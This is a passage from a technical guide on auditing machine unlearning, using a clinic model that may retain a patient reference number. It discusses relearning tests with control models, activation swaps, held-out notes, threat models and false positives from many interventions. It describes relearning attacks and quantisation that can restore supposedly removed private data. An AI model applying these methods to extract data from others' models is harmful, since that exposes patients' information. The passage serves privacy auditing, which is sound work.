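Suppose the clinic's model gives the reference number a probability above 0.9 after four training steps on the note. If a control model fine-tuned without the note also takes four steps, the fast recovery is no evidence of a trace. If the control takes 12, the clinic's model probably retained something from the note. Both models need the same optimiser, learning rate and batches, and the auditor should repeat the test with several notes.

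Rupa and Andy ran a relearning test without this control. They took a small transformer that had memorised a secret and edited different parts of the model to stop recall. They then trained the model on the secret until the secret's probability exceeded 0.90.

| Edited part | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
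| Embeddings | 2 |

They conclude that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. That may be true, but they don't report how many steps a model that had never seen the secret would need to learn it. If such a model also needed only two or three, the table would not show whether the secret was still stored. A difference of a step or so between edits also means little, because the table lists two steps for the unedited model, which could already recite the secret before relearning began.

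As a partial control in their indirect test, they trained the edited model for 50 steps on background text that didn't contain the secret. The secret's probability never rose above 0.0026, and in a randomly initialised model it stayed below 0.016. So this edit survived unrelated training but not training on the secret itself. A relearning test needs a comparison model that has learned the language but not the secret. A randomly initialised model is a poor substitute for that, and the clean teacher from their distillation experiment is closer.

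Experiments on image generators show how much the control can change the conclusion. *UNO* (2025) describes models that had unlearned one class of images and were then trained on 20 examples of it for 50 steps. The control was a model retrained without that class and then given the same training on the 20 examples. The unlearned models produced fewer images of the class than the control on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Only the face models therefore showed signs of a remaining trace, which their output immediately after unlearning would not have revealed.

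An even stronger test uses held-out material. The auditor could train the clinic's model and a control on 50 notes, then test both on 50 others that the clinic's model had originally trained on. If the clinic's model starts giving the right numbers for the other notes and the control doesn't, those numbers can't have come from the relearning.

The final score on held-out material is also easier to compare between models than the size of the recovery. Suppose relearning raises one model's score from 10% to 40% and another's from 35% to 50%. The first model gains twice as much, but the second reveals more afterwards. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends held-out accuracy for this reason, and also compares models that start from nearly the same score.

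A failed relearning test is also limited evidence, because the result depends on the optimiser and the data used. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), relearning with SGD, a common optimiser, recovered nothing from the models tested or from a control trained only on the data to be kept. Another optimiser, Adafactor, damaged every model too badly for the test to be useful. Relearning was most effective with the AdamW optimiser and access to the forgotten examples themselves. Paraphrases of those examples recovered much less.

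A model may also fail to relearn because it no longer works properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B after attempts to remove hazardous knowledge. The versions produced by two methods that left general behaviour largely intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

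### Facts that fail in a new context

A model may recall a fact in answer to one question and fail to use it in another. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,000 biomedical facts, such as which protein is expressed in embryos and which drug targets that protein. They then asked questions that combined two facts, such as which drug targets the protein expressed in embryos. LLaMA 3.2 3B answered 99.3% of the original single-fact questions correctly but only 12.6% of the combined ones.

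The researchers next used a form of activation replacement within a single model. They copied the internal state at the name of the first item in the question (here, "embryo") from one layer into another while the model processed the same question. As a control, they inserted the corresponding state from an unrelated question.

| State inserted | Exact-match score on combined questions |
|---|---|
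| None | 0.126 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.207 |
| From the same question, at another layer | 0.404 |

The model's own state helped more than an unrelated one, which suggests that information it needed was present but in the wrong layer. But some of the difference may come from extra attempts. For the model's own state, the researchers tried every pair of source and target layers, or 784 combinations in a 28-layer model, and counted a question as solved if any of them worked. They always put the unrelated state into the layer it came from, which allowed at most 28 attempts.

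They describe the higher score as an upper bound, and choosing the layers that produce it requires knowing the right answer. Their practical method gives a more modest result. It trains the model to make the states in one fixed pair of layers more alike, with no search at test time. This raised the same model's score from 0.132 to 0.157, and that of a Qwen model of similar size from 0.096 to 0.187.

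The study concerns facts, where one entity name was enough for a correct answer, so the result may not apply to verbatim text. The models could also state each fact when asked directly, so they had clearly learned it. For the clinic, the study is a reason to ask for the reference number in several ways, including the form used in training, before turning to internal methods.

### Does a hidden trace matter?

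A trace that nobody can reach may not matter for the threat the clinic is worried about. If outsiders can only send prompts, an attack that requires changing the model's weights doesn't put patients at risk. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) assumes for its main tests that the attacker doesn't have the exact text to be forgotten. This rules out relearning on the clinic note itself, which makes sense for privacy because an attacker who has the note already knows the number.

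Ruling out that attack does not make a model safe. The researchers also tried to restore forgotten knowledge using unrelated facts, and the score for an earlier method designed to resist this still rose to 58% on the paper's measure. When they tested their own method on one topic, they recovered little beyond the facts they had supplied.

The threat can also change after the audit, because the clinic may publish the weights, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, or let customers fine-tune it. According to Rupa and Andy, other researchers found that quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, can by itself reverse unlearning. The auditor should therefore test the version the clinic will release and state which kinds of access the result covers.

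The opposite risk is that a strong enough intervention can produce the answer even if the model never memorised it. Suppose an auditor tries 100,000 random changes to a model that never saw the note, and each change makes it write five random digits. The chance that at least one of them produces 58203 is about 63%. If the auditor reports only that change, they will seem to have uncovered a hidden memory.

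Trying *N* interventions and keeping the best makes a lucky success at most *N* times as likely. With 784 interventions, the chance of producing a random five-digit number by luck is below 0.8%, so a success would be good evidence. But if the model would guess a drug's name correctly 1% of the time, 784 attempts might be enough to find it by luck. Duan and colleagues' 200 noisy models could not plausibly have produced 64 random tokens by luck, although they might have produced a stock disclaimer. This limit does not apply to training on the answer or fitting a map on it. As with maps between models, the auditor should choose the intervention using some notes, test it on others and repeat the procedure on a control model.

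### Four possible results

In the table, "recall" means the model outputs the text under the tested prompts and a control model doesn't. "Internal evidence" means a probe, a swap of internal states or a relearning test gives a clearly stronger result on the model than on a control model. The low recall of many distilled students belongs in one of the last two rows, depending on the results of internal tests.

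| Recall | Internal evidence | Warranted conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training on the text made the model able to reproduce it, and the internal test has found at least part of what training changed. | Change that part and see whether recall stops, using a random change of the same size as a control. Repeat with reworded prompts. |
| Yes | No | The model memorised the text. The information may be spread out, or in a form that the internal test can't detect. | Swap states with the control model at more layers, and at several positions at once. |
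| No | Yes | Training left a trace of the text. It may be only a sign of familiarity, with too little information to recover the wording. | Calculate the probability of the exact text and try other prompts. Train a probe to read the content itself, such as the digits, and test it on held-out notes. |
| No | No | The tests found no trace, and recall is below the calculated bound for the prompts and decoding method used. The text could still be stored. | Run the same tests on canaries with the same exposure count to find out how often they miss memorised text. |
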